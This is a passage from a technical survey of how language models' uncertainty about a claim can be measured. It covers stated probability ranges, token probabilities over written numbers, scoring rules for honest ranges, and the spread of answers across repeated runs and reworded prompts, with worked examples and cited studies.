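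Nobody knows how wide a range should be for an ordinary question, so Yang and colleagues built a puzzle in which they could vary ambiguity and evidence separately. The model sees pairs of letter strings and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. The software then changes letters to lower case at random. More examples make the rule clearer, but however many the model sees, it can't predict which letters will be lower case.

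In one test, GPT-5-mini received 80 examples while the chance of a lower-case letter rose from 0 to 50 percent. Uncertainty based on plain confidence (1 minus a single stated confidence) rose roughly in line with that chance, while the widths of the stated ranges stayed about level. In another test, the chance stayed at 25 percent while the number of examples grew to 80. The model's error rate fell as examples accumulated, and the stated ranges narrowed with it, but plain confidence didn't reflect the improvement. In both tests, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates over repeated runs followed the same pattern as the stated ranges.

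A fixed habit of hedging does not easily explain these results, since a habit tied to the topic would give ranges of similar width for 5 examples and for 80. Ranges near 0 or 100 percent also have less room to be wide, so they could narrow because the model had become more confident. That explanation seems less likely here because plain confidence did not improve. The bounds reading fits well, but so does the quantile reading, because a second-order distribution over the answer's probability would also narrow as the rule became clearer. The tests used one small model and one artificial task.

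### Ranges as a sign of wrong answers

Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and from MAQA and AmbigQA, which ask for free-form answers. For the comparison below, they kept only the questions with one correct answer. They sampled 200 questions from each dataset and repeated each experiment five times.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The repeated-runs method takes the lowest and highest of five estimates from the same model.

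| Model and questions | Stated range | Lowest and highest of five runs | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.776 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.733 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.689 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.669 |
| Average rank among ten methods | 2.33 | 2.67 | 4.17 |

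Stated ranges had the best average rank, but most of their advantage over plain confidence came from Gemini, where they led by 0.04 to 0.05. For GPT-5, the differences were between -0.004 and 0.013, no larger than the usual variation between repetitions. Intervals from repeated runs did better than stated ranges on all three datasets for GPT-5 and worse on all three for Gemini.

These scores measure how well each kind of interval detects errors, not how closely the two kinds agree. The scoring uses only the order of the widths, so if one method gave widths of 40 points for every wrong answer and 10 for every right one, and another gave 8 and 2, both would score a perfect 1 despite the fivefold difference in width. Two methods with the same imperfect score could also fail on different questions. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the two widths question by question.

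Such a comparison would also need new prompts. The range prompt asks how likely an answer is to be correct, but the prompt for repeated runs asks how likely it is to come up as a response. A popular misconception could be a likely response and still be wrong, so the two intervals may differ because they concern different probabilities.

Testing whether stated ranges detect errors doesn't isolate the effect of width either. A model may write "90 to 97 percent" when it is confident and "30 to 60 percent" when it isn't, in which case the location of the range alone would reveal many errors. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring lack of knowledge by comparing the model's probabilities for different answers with reference probabilities. They estimated the reference probabilities from how often questions and answers occur together in a large body of text. The widths of the stated ranges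 followed the distance between the two sets of probabilities more closely than plain confidence did.

On AmbigQA, the answers that the models chose matched those with the highest lower probability more closely than those with the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. Suppose one answer has a range of 40 to 50 percent and another has a range of 20 to 75 percent. A cautious chooser would compare the lower ends and pick the first, while someone comparing the upper ends or the midpoints would pick the second.

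This finding fits cautious choice under a credal set, but the answer with the highest lower probability will often have the highest midpoint too, and the comparison didn't include midpoints. The model might also have written a high lower probability to fit an answer it was already likely to give. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully verify their assumption that models understand the prompts and express uncertainty in a roughly rational way.

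### Rewarding an honest range

Asking a model for defensible bounds doesn't reward it for reporting them honestly. Training could, if it used a scoring rule that gave the honest range the best score. Such rules exist for ranges on quantities such as a city's population. *LLMs are Overconfident* uses the Winkler score, which penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the true value. But a claim's probability has no observable true value to score against, and *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) found no equivalent rule for second-order distributions.

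Credal sets are no easier to reward, as an example with the bridge shows. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability $q$ that the bridge will open in time receives a reward of $1-(o-q)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is strictly proper for point estimates. A forecaster who has a precise credence $p$ and reports it expects a reward of $1-p(1-p)$, which is 0.79 for a credence of 0.3, 0.7525 for 0.45 and 0.76 for 0.6.

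Now the researcher adds a reward for the answer "30 to 60 percent". A forecaster whose credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 should never expect to do better with another answer, whichever probability function in the set they use. The range must therefore have an expected reward of at least 0.79 when the probability is 0.3 and at least 0.76 when it is 0.6. The expected reward of any fixed answer changes linearly with the probability, so at 0.45, halfway between, it must be at least 0.775. But a forecaster with a precise credence of 0.45 expects only 0.7525 for reporting it, and would do better by falsely reporting the range.

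Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that this problem is general. If a scoring rule makes honesty at least as good as any other answer according to every probability function in the forecaster's set, it must give all forecasts the same score. They trace this to indecision, because the forecaster has no way to choose between two answers when some functions favour one and others favour the other.

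In their solution, the user of the forecast announces how they will combine the probabilities in the set, for instance by averaging them or preparing for the worst case. The forecaster then receives a share of the user's gains. This removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't make the honest range better than every alternative. If the user takes the midpoint, "45 percent" leads to the same decision as "30 to 60 percent" and earns the forecaster the same reward. Singh and colleagues prove that the same weakness affects every fixed method that respects unanimous preferences within the set.

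Random choice can fix this. Suppose the user announces that, after receiving a range from $\underline{q}$ to $\overline{q}$, they will draw a number $\lambda$ evenly between 0 and 1 and act on

$$q_\lambda=\underline{q}+\lambda(\overline{q}-\underline{q}).$$

If the forecaster resolves their own indecision with the same $\lambda$, their probability for each draw is $0.3+0.3\lambda$. Only the answer "30 to 60 percent" matches this for every draw. Answering "45 percent" instead would lower the squared-error reward by 0.0075 on average, so the honest range is strictly best, although the advantage is small on a scale from 0 to 1. For a forecaster with a precise credence of 0.45, the best answer under the same rule is "45 percent".

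The method works only if the forecaster adopts the user's way of combining probabilities, and a language model might not. Singh and colleagues leave applying the method to machine learning for future research.

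## Token probabilities over the numbers a model could write

A researcher can read a model's probability distribution over numbers directly from its token probabilities, whereas a stated range depends on how well the model can describe its own uncertainty. The method depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because some tokenizers keep "45" as one token and others split it into "4" and "5".

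### Recovering the distribution

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the credences of eight open models in 45 claims, such as that humans will land on Mars before 2040. One of the models, Llama-3.1, has a tokenizer that represents each number from 00 to 99 as a single token. Running the prompt through the model once therefore gives a probability for each of the 100 numbers, and Dhayalkar rescales these probabilities to sum to 1.

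Qwen and Gemma models write numbers one digit at a time. The probability of a two-digit number is then the probability of its first digit times the probability of its second digit given the first:

$$P(45)=P(4)\times P(5\mid 4).$$

If the imaginary model wrote numbers this way, its distribution for the bridge would break down as follows.

| Number | Probability of the first digit | Probability of the second digit, given the first | Probability of the number |
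|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 42 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

All other numbers share the remaining 0.03. Dhayalkar gets every second-digit probability by adding each of the ten possible first digits to the prompt and running the ten versions through the model together. Dhayalkar then keeps only the mean of the distribution, although the same probabilities would also give its spread.

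Dhayalkar's prompt asks for exactly two digits, so a "4" can only begin a number in the forties. If the prompt allows one-digit answers, "4" could also be the whole answer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) faced this problem in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, which studies the numbers that models choose in economic games. They count a single digit as a complete answer only if the next token ends the text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only the first digit after "0." in the model's stated confidence. Its method averages over the ten possible digits, counting "4" as 0.45. This is simpler, but it can't distinguish 40 percent from 45 percent.

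Commercial services make the probabilities of two-digit numbers harder to recover, because they usually return second-digit probabilities only for the first digit that the model wrote. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use a shortcut that averages each digit separately, as if the two were independent. For the bridge, the five listed numbers have a mean of 43.6. The shortcut gives 43.9 if the model wrote a number in the forties, 40.7 if it wrote "50" and 45.7 if it wrote "35". Merdjanovska and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable because the first digit matters most. That is fair for the mean, but the shortcut is less suitable for measuring spread because it gives probability to numbers such as 55 that the model would almost never write.

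Services also return only the most likely tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails received the top 20 and assigned the missing probability to one extra "other" token. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies 1-to-5 ratings, gives any rating missing from the top 20 a probability of 0.00001. Montero-Porras and colleagues receive only five tokens at each position. They exclude a distribution from analyses that need a complete one if the valid answers among those five have a total probability below 0.90. Freedman and Toni also use the top five, but their printed formula doesn't rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If five numbers had a probability-weighted average of 50 and a total probability of 0.90, the formula would give 45.

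Missing probability affects the spread more than the mean. If a service returned only the five numbers in the table, the imaginary model's mean could be anywhere from 42.3 to 45.3, depending on where the missing 0.03 of probability lay. Its standard deviation would be about 4 points if the missing probability lay near the middle, but about 10 if it all lay on 100 percent.

### Temperature and the width of the distribution

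In Freedman and Toni's example, 95 has a probability of 0.803 and 90 has 0.179, while 98, 85 and 80 share the remaining 0.018. The mean is 94.05. With $t_i$ for each number and $p_i$ for its probability, the variance is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(t_i-94.05)^2\approx 4.59,$$

so the standard deviation is about 2.1 points. The numbers 85 and 80 account for a sixth of the variance, although their combined probability is less than 1 percent.

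Changing the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. The table assumes the printed probabilities are for a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of 95 | Probability of 90 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.179 | 94.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.893 | 0.105 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
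| 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 94.8 | 1.1 |

Halving the temperature roughly halves the spread here and moves the mean towards the most likely number. Freedman and Toni sampled written estimates at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until they hold the chosen share of the probability, and discards the rest. With these settings, the model would write only 95 or 90 for this claim, however often it ran. A sampling spread is therefore hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

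### Incoherence in the averaged estimates

Averaging over the number distribution removes chance variation between runs. If that variation were the main reason models' probabilities break the rules of probability, the averages should be much more coherent than written estimates. Freedman and Toni's experiment allows a rough test of this.

GPT-4o wrote claims with intended probabilities from 10 to 90 percent. Removing near-duplicates and claims that nobody could reasonably assign a probability left 517 claims. GPT-4o then wrote three variants of each: its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. The more specific version should get a lower probability than the original, and the more general version a higher one.

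Freedman and Toni tested six models on 400 of the claims and GPT-4o on 100. When the models simply wrote a probability, they gave the more specific version of a claim a lower probability in 58 percent of pairs on average, and the more general version a higher probability in 72 percent. In 72 percent of pairs, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to less than 90 percent or more than 110 percent.

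The token-probability averages cover only the two OpenAI models, because the open models didn't reliably answer with a number alone. The table compares those averages with the mean of five written estimates.

| Share of pairs, in percent | GPT-4o mini, written | GPT-4o mini, tokens | GPT-4o, written | GPT-4o, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More specific claim gets a lower probability | 62.7 | 71.2 | 66 | 76 |
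| More general claim gets a higher probability | 77.1 | 82.5 | 74 | 83 |
| Claim and negation miss 100 by more than 10 points | 52.9 | 54.9 | 59 | 58 |

The ordering improved by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the sums hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, because the test counts equal probabilities as a failure. A model that tends to use round numbers will often write "90%" for both versions of a claim, while two weighted averages are rarely identical. More than half of the sums were still off by over 10 points, so chance variation between runs explains little of this incoherence.

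### A token's probability and an event's probability

GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a token probability close to 1 in the coin-flip test, but it described the correct odds in follow-up conversations about chance events. Toney-Wails and Wails explain that a model's outputs reflect patterns in its training data, and ordinary training doesn't require token probabilities to match the odds of a coin.

The wording of the prompt also changes these probabilities. When GPT-4.1 picked a Shakespeare play, the play it chose had an average token probability of 0.66. When the prompt asked for a choice "uniformly at random", the average fell to 0.20, still far above the 0.026 that each play would have if all were equally likely.

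In Freedman and Toni's example, 0.803 is the probability that the model writes "95". It is not the probability that the claim is true, or that 95 percent is the right credence. Treating the probabilities of the different numbers as a second-order distribution also requires assuming that the model's probability of writing each number roughly matches the probability it assigns to that number being the right credence.

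Models tend to write certain numbers more than others, which makes this assumption doubtful. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence in its answers on SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of sentences. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of the time it gave 95 percent. If a model gives "94" almost no probability, this is probably because it rarely writes that number, not because it judges 95 percent plausible and 94 percent implausible.

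Training can also narrow the distribution on purpose. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train models to state how likely their answers are to be right. Their loss function takes the squared error of every percentage the model could write and weights it by that percentage's token probability. If the answer is right with probability $\eta$ and the model writes $i$ percent with probability $q_i$, the expected loss works out as

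$$\eta(1-\eta)+\sum_i q_i\left(\eta-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the model is right 45 percent of the time. Always writing "45" gives an expected loss of 0.2475, while writing "30" half the time and "60" the other half gives 0.27. The loss is lowest when all the probability is on one number, even if the model is very unsure which number is right. So if a model had fully minimised this loss, a narrow distribution over numbers would not show whether its credence was precise. Training with this loss did make stated confidence much more accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 48 to 4 percentage points on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training.

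The token probabilities of a model's answer are a poor substitute for its probabilities over the confidence numbers it could write. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that answer token probabilities explained only 4.9 percent of the variation in a model's stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token probability with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 62 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the model and the test. For confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100, the figure was 51 to 68 percent. Stated confidence was usually the better predictor of whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer.

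### Repeated sampling without written reasoning

Without written reasoning, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens discarded, repeated sampling only estimates the number distribution. If a number has probability $p$, its share of the answers in $n$ runs has a standard error (its typical distance from $p$) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For "45", which has a probability of 0.46, the standard error of the observed share is 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 100. A small sample can easily miss rare numbers. For example, "42" has a probability of 0.04, so 20 runs have a 44 percent chance of not producing it. More runs bring the observed shares closer to the number distribution, but they add no independent evidence about the model's credence.

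Merdjanovska and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared the mean of four written confidence estimates with the average over digit probabilities from a single run. They measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On a scale where higher is better, the two methods scored 0.734 and 0.736, but the first required four times as many runs.

Observed shares can differ from reported probabilities because of how the software samples answers. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked DeepSeek-Chat to roll a die, it answered "4" in all five runs with the plain prompt, although the average reported probability of its answer was about 0.3. If the service had sampled from those probabilities, the chance of five 4s in a row would have been less than 1 percent. The service may have used a lower temperature for sampling than for the probabilities it reported.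 Anyone using a commercial service should check for this before interpreting a difference between the two measurements.

### Variation within and between reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes to work through a question before it answers. With reasoning, estimates can vary because different traces lead to different conclusions, or because the model could still write several numbers after the same trace. The law of total variance separates these two sources. For an estimate $X$ and a trace $R$,

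$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid R)\right]}_{\text{within traces}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[X\mid R]\right)}_{\text{between traces}}.$$

*MMR1* (2025) applies the same formula to whether a model's answers are correct, rather than to the percentages themselves, as here. Suppose the imaginary model focuses on public finances in half its runs and engineering in the other half.

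| Focus of the trace | Numbers the model could write next | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finances | 30 (0.9) or 35 (0.1) | 30.5 | 1.5 |
| Engineering | 55 (0.9) or 50 (0.1) | 54.5 | 1.5 |

The variance within traces is 2.25. The two means lie 12 points either side of 42.5, so the variance between traces is 144. The total variance is 146.25, which gives a standard deviation of 12.1 points. The number distribution after a single trace has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, about an eighth of the full spread, because the trace, which might end with "perhaps 30 percent", has already narrowed the choice of number.

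Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using models that score the quality of a text from 1 to 9. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. They suggest that the initial uncertainty disappears as the model commits to one line of reasoning. They generated each reasoning trace by always taking the most likely token, so their figures with reasoning leave out variation between traces.

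The narrowing also removed useful information in their task. When they used the mean of the distribution as the score, the models predicted human preferences better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But a sharp distribution can still be accurate. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also finds lower token entropy when models reason, and lower entropy for correct answers than for incorrect ones. If every trace for a sum ends in the same result, the distribution after any one of them describes the model's answers accurately, but a researcher has to run several traces to find out whether they all agree.

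The full number distribution is the average over traces. With $K$ traces $r_1,\dots,r_K$, an estimate of it is

$$\hat P(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(x\mid r_k).$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses this kind of average to define how likely a reasoning model is to give each answer. For the bridge, the full distribution gives 0.45 each to 30 and 55, and 0.05 each to 35 and 50. With only five traces, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them have the same focus, and the variation between traces would then seem to be zero. If a model's token probabilities are hidden, repeated answers can show the total spread but can't directly separate its two parts.

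### Reading the distribution from internal activations

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the distribution of a number before a language model had written its first digit. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some property from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes text.

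One study gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. One set of probes, trained on the model's activations, learned to predict the mean, the median and the number the model writes when it always takes the most likely token. A second set learned to predict seven quantiles, from 2.5 to 97.5 percent, which give a median and intervals. On artificial series, the probes' 90 percent intervals contained 90.5 to 91.3 percent of the model's own samples, and their 50 percent intervals contained 48.2 to 52.7 percent. The activations therefore carry information about the spread of the model's answers as well as their likely value.

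Probes could reduce the need for repeated sampling. For predicting the next value in a series, the probe's estimate of the mean was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. But the probes worked less well on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained them on part of a collection of real series, their 90 percent intervals contained 88.5 percent of the model's samples for other series from the same datasets, but only 82.1 percent for datasets left out of training. Probes trained only on artificial series had intervals that contained 67.7 percent. Each language model also needs its own probe.

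Piskorz and colleagues trained the probes on answers sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, so the probes' agreement with sampling isn't independent evidence of what the model believes. The probes predict which numbers the model would write, including any preference for round ones. The study also covered the next value in a series, which is a quantity rather than the probability of a claim. To apply the method to claims, a researcher would have to train a probe on a model's repeated probability estimates for many claims, then test it on claims not used in training.

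## Spread across repeated answers and reworded prompts

A researcher can collect repeated point estimates from almost any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable. To compare the estimates with a stated range such as "30 to 60 percent", the researcher needs to measure their spread, and some common measures depend on how many times the researcher runs the prompt.

### Measures of spread and the number of runs

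The size of the spread depends on the measure. The standard deviation uses every estimate, a quantile range covers a chosen central share of them, such as the middle half, and the minimum-to-maximum range depends only on the two most extreme. For the imaginary model's twenty estimates, the standard deviation is about 4 points, the middle half spans 5 points (40 to 45 percent), and the full range spans 15 points (35 to 50 percent).

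With more runs, the standard deviation and the quantile range settle near fixed values. The minimum-to-maximum range can only stay the same or grow, because each new estimate either falls inside it or extends it. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an estimate is at most $x$, the expected range after $n$ runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]=\int\left(1-F(x)^n-(1-F(x))^n\right)dx.$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that $x$ lies between the lowest and highest estimates. The table applies this formula to estimates that roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. The last column shows the range in which the sample standard deviation would fall 95 percent of the time.

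| Runs | Expected minimum-to-maximum range | Standard deviation calculated from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

If these estimates centre on 0.45, twenty runs will on average span 0.30 to 0.60, which is the stated range for the bridge. Five runs would span about 0.36 to 0.54 and make the stated range look too wide, while a hundred would span about 0.25 to 0.65 and make it look too narrow. A researcher could therefore produce a match or a mismatch by choosing the number of runs. Yang, Muandet and colleagues compared stated ranges with intervals from five runs. If the estimates were roughly normal, twenty runs would have made those intervals about 60 percent wider.

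Real estimates cluster on round numbers, so the range grows in jumps. In 3 percent of runs, the imaginary model gives a number other than its usual five. The chance of getting at least one such number is 14 percent in five runs, 46 percent in twenty and 95 percent in a hundred. A single answer of 20 or 70 widens the range by 15 or 20 points.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked models for a traveller's probabilities of choosing each of 300 American airports, and repeated each prompt up to 20 times. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B gave some probability to 19 airports in its first answer and to 32 across all 20 answers. For a smaller Llama model, the count rose from 29 to 100. The most probable destinations settled quickly, and most of the remaining variation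 was among unlikely ones. These probabilities describe preferences rather than confidence in a claim, but they show that the extremes of a distribution can keep spreading after its centre has settled.

The standard deviation avoids this growth, but a few runs estimate it poorly. If the true value is 0.08 for two claims, five runs of each could easily give 0.04 for one and 0.12 for the other. Averaging over many claims gives a good estimate of a model's typical spread, but testing whether the model varies more on claims with wider stated ranges requires more runs per claim.

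### How a precise credence can produce varied answers

A wide spread doesn't require an imprecise belief. The Bayesian Sampler, a psychological theory of how people judge probabilities, shows how one precise credence can produce very different answers. According to the theory, a person who judges a claim draws a small number of mental samples, for instance by imagining ways events could unfold. They count how many make the claim true, then pull the result towards 50 percent to allow for having so few samples. With $N$ samples, of which $k$ make the claim true, the answer is

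$$\text{estimate}=\frac{k+b}{N+2b}.$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the pull. It has the same effect as adding $b$ samples in which the claim is true and $b$ in which it is false. If the person's credence is $\theta$, each sample makes the claim true with probability $\theta$, so $k$ has a binomial distribution. The estimates then have

$$\text{mean}=\frac{N\theta+b}{N+2b},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{N\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2b)^2}.$$

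Suppose the credence is 0.45, with $N=10$ and $b=1$. If four samples make the claim true, the answer is 5/12, or about 42 percent. If seven do, it is 8/12, or about 67 percent. The mean answer is 0.458 and the standard deviation is 0.131, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 0.33 to 0.59. About 80 percent of the answers fall between 30 and 60 percent, even though the credence is always exactly 0.45.

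| Credence | Mental samples | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.458 | 0.131 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.451 | 0.049 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.021 |

The table uses $b=1$ throughout. Averaging many answers removes the random variation but not the pull towards 50 percent. If someone with a credence of 5 percent draws ten mental samples each time, their answers will average 12.5 percent, however often a researcher asks. The spread also depends on the number of mental samples, so researchers can't use it to measure how imprecise the credence is. Under the theory, the imaginary model's spread of about 4 points would require about 150 samples per answer.

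Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events set in 2025, half about English weather and half about politics, technology and society. The models estimated the probability of each event and of combinations of the two, such as "A and B" or "A or B", replying only with a number between 0 and 1. Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1.

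All four models' estimates varied most for events with average estimates near 0.5 and least for those near 0 and 1, as people's do, so plotting variance against the mean gives an upside-down U. In the Bayesian Sampler, this shape comes from the term $\theta(1-\theta)$. Estimates from the larger models in each family varied less, which would correspond to more mental samples per answer.

The models' probabilities also broke the rules of probability in a way the theory predicts. For any events A and B,

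$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

Each estimate contains the constant $b/(N+2b)$, which is 0.083 for ten samples and $b=1$. This equation adds two estimates and subtracts one, so one constant remains and the result averages 0.083 instead of zero. Equations that add two more estimates than they subtract should average twice that, and equations that add and subtract the same number should average zero. The models' errors followed this pattern.

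This fits the Bayesian Sampler, but also other explanations. In a rival theory, people misread some of their mental samples, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't separate the two. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because it resembles an existing account of how language models learn. They also note that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would violate the equations in a similar way, so a habit of writing mid-range numbers could explain part of the result.

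Another reason the upside-down U is weak evidence is that estimates with a mean near 0 or 1 can't vary much, whatever produces them. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ has a variance of at most $m(1-m)$.

Neither theory explains all the incoherence in models' estimates. In both, the average estimates for a claim and its negation add up to 1, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other. But more than half of the sums in Freedman and Toni's test still differed from 1 by over 10 points after averaging over token probabilities. Their models must therefore also have treated the claim and its negation differently, perhaps because of the wording.

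Zhu and Griffiths also offer a mathematical link between the theory and language models that allows a different reading of the spread. They write the number distribution as

$$p(w\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(w\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta,$$

where $w$ is the number the model writes and $\theta$ is the underlying probability of the event. They then assume that a model always writes the $\theta$ it has inferred. Under that assumption the number distribution is a second-order distribution, and the spread reflects uncertainty about the probability instead of noise around a known credence. The derivation also requires an assumption about the order of words that, as they note, may not hold for individual tokens.

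No one seems to have tested the theory on newer models. Testing it would be harder on models that reason before answering, because the written reasoning would add variation that Zhu and Griffiths's prompts excluded.

### Run-to-run variation in recent systems

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, report one of the clearest recent figures for probabilities of real events. In their system, AuditForecast, a language model first searches for data and calculates a starting probability, for example from how much a share price usually moves in a day. It then looks for evidence the calculation left out and gives each item a multiplier. The software converts the starting probability $p_0$ into odds, $p_0/(1-p_0)$, applies the multipliers and converts the result back into a probability.

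They ran the whole process five times on 50 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The standard deviation of a question's estimates averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 0.10 for 94 to 96 percent of the questions. If the estimates for a question are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.04, five runs will span about 9 percentage points on average and twenty will span about 15. It would take several thousand runs to span 30 points, the width of the stated range for the bridge.

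The variation is small given that each run did its own searches and could find different evidence. The system fixes much of the procedure, which may partly explain this. For questions about whether a share would close within or above a given price, 91.8 percent of GPT-5.4's forecasts used the same kind of calculation. The multipliers for recurring items of evidence also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.074 on a logarithmic scale for GPT-5.4. A change of that size in one multiplier moves a forecast near 45 percent by about 2 percentage points. The figure of 0.04 therefore applies to GPT-5.4 working within this system, and its forecasts might vary more if it simply wrote a number.

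Some studies report stability as a share of variance, which doesn't directly give the size of the spread. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict how chief financial officers had rated their optimism about the American economy on a scale from 0 to 100. They made three calls for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96 percent of the variance in the scores was between survey responses and 4 percent was between repeated calls. Given the overall variation in the scores, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 points between calls.

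The 96 percent partly reflects how much the executives and economic conditions differed. If the typical predictions had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same variation between calls would have made up about 30 percent of the variance. The ratings also aren't probabilities, and for many executives the prompt included their earlier ratings, which probably kept the answers close together.

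Models can vary more when they write a probability from a short description. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that probabilities for medical diagnoses had a typical deviation of about 0.10 between runs of the same prompt and typically differed by about 0.12 when the prompt changed. Noise may explain much of the second figure, because two single answers with a deviation of 0.10 would differ by about 0.14 even if the prompt stayed the same.

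### Separating wording from chance

The same problem affects any comparison that uses one answer per wording. If wording has no effect and a model's estimates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs, five wordings with one run each will still give estimates that span 19 points on average. Averaging twenty runs for each wording reduces this span to about 4 points, so a larger one would be good evidence that wording matters.

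A variance decomposition makes the separation explicit. Let $p_{wr}$ be the estimate from run $r$ of wording $w$. It is the sum of an overall mean $m$, an effect $a_w$ of the wording and chance variation $e_{wr}$:

$$p_{wr}=m+a_w+e_{wr}.$$

If the wording effects have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the chance variation has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the average of $R$ runs for one wording varies between wordings with variance

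$$\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}.$$

To estimate the effect of wording, the researcher calculates the variance of the wording averages and subtracts the chance variance divided by $R$. Suppose the imaginary model's averages for five wordings are 35, 40, 40, 50 and 55 percent, the same as its medians. Their variance is 67.5. The standard deviation between runs is 4.2 points, so chance contributes 17.7/20, or about 0.9, of that variance. Subtracting this leaves 66.6, which gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points between wordings, nearly twice that between runs.

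Without repeated runs, $R$ is 1 and the two variances can't be separated. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how rewording affects models' performance, describes a decomposition into the difficulty of the test items, the effect of the prompt and variation between runs. Its main results omit the separate term for runs, so it treats the prompt component as an upper limit on the effect of rewording.

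The number of wordings matters as much as the number of runs. If the effects of different wordings follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 8.2 points across five wordings is consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 5 to 24 points. Adding runs to the same five wordings would hardly narrow this range. With 100 runs in total, the overall average for the bridge would have a standard error of 8.2 points with one wording, 3.7 with five wordings and 1.2 with fifty wordings run twice each. If there are many wordings, two runs of each are enough to separate the spread between wordings from the spread between repeated runs.

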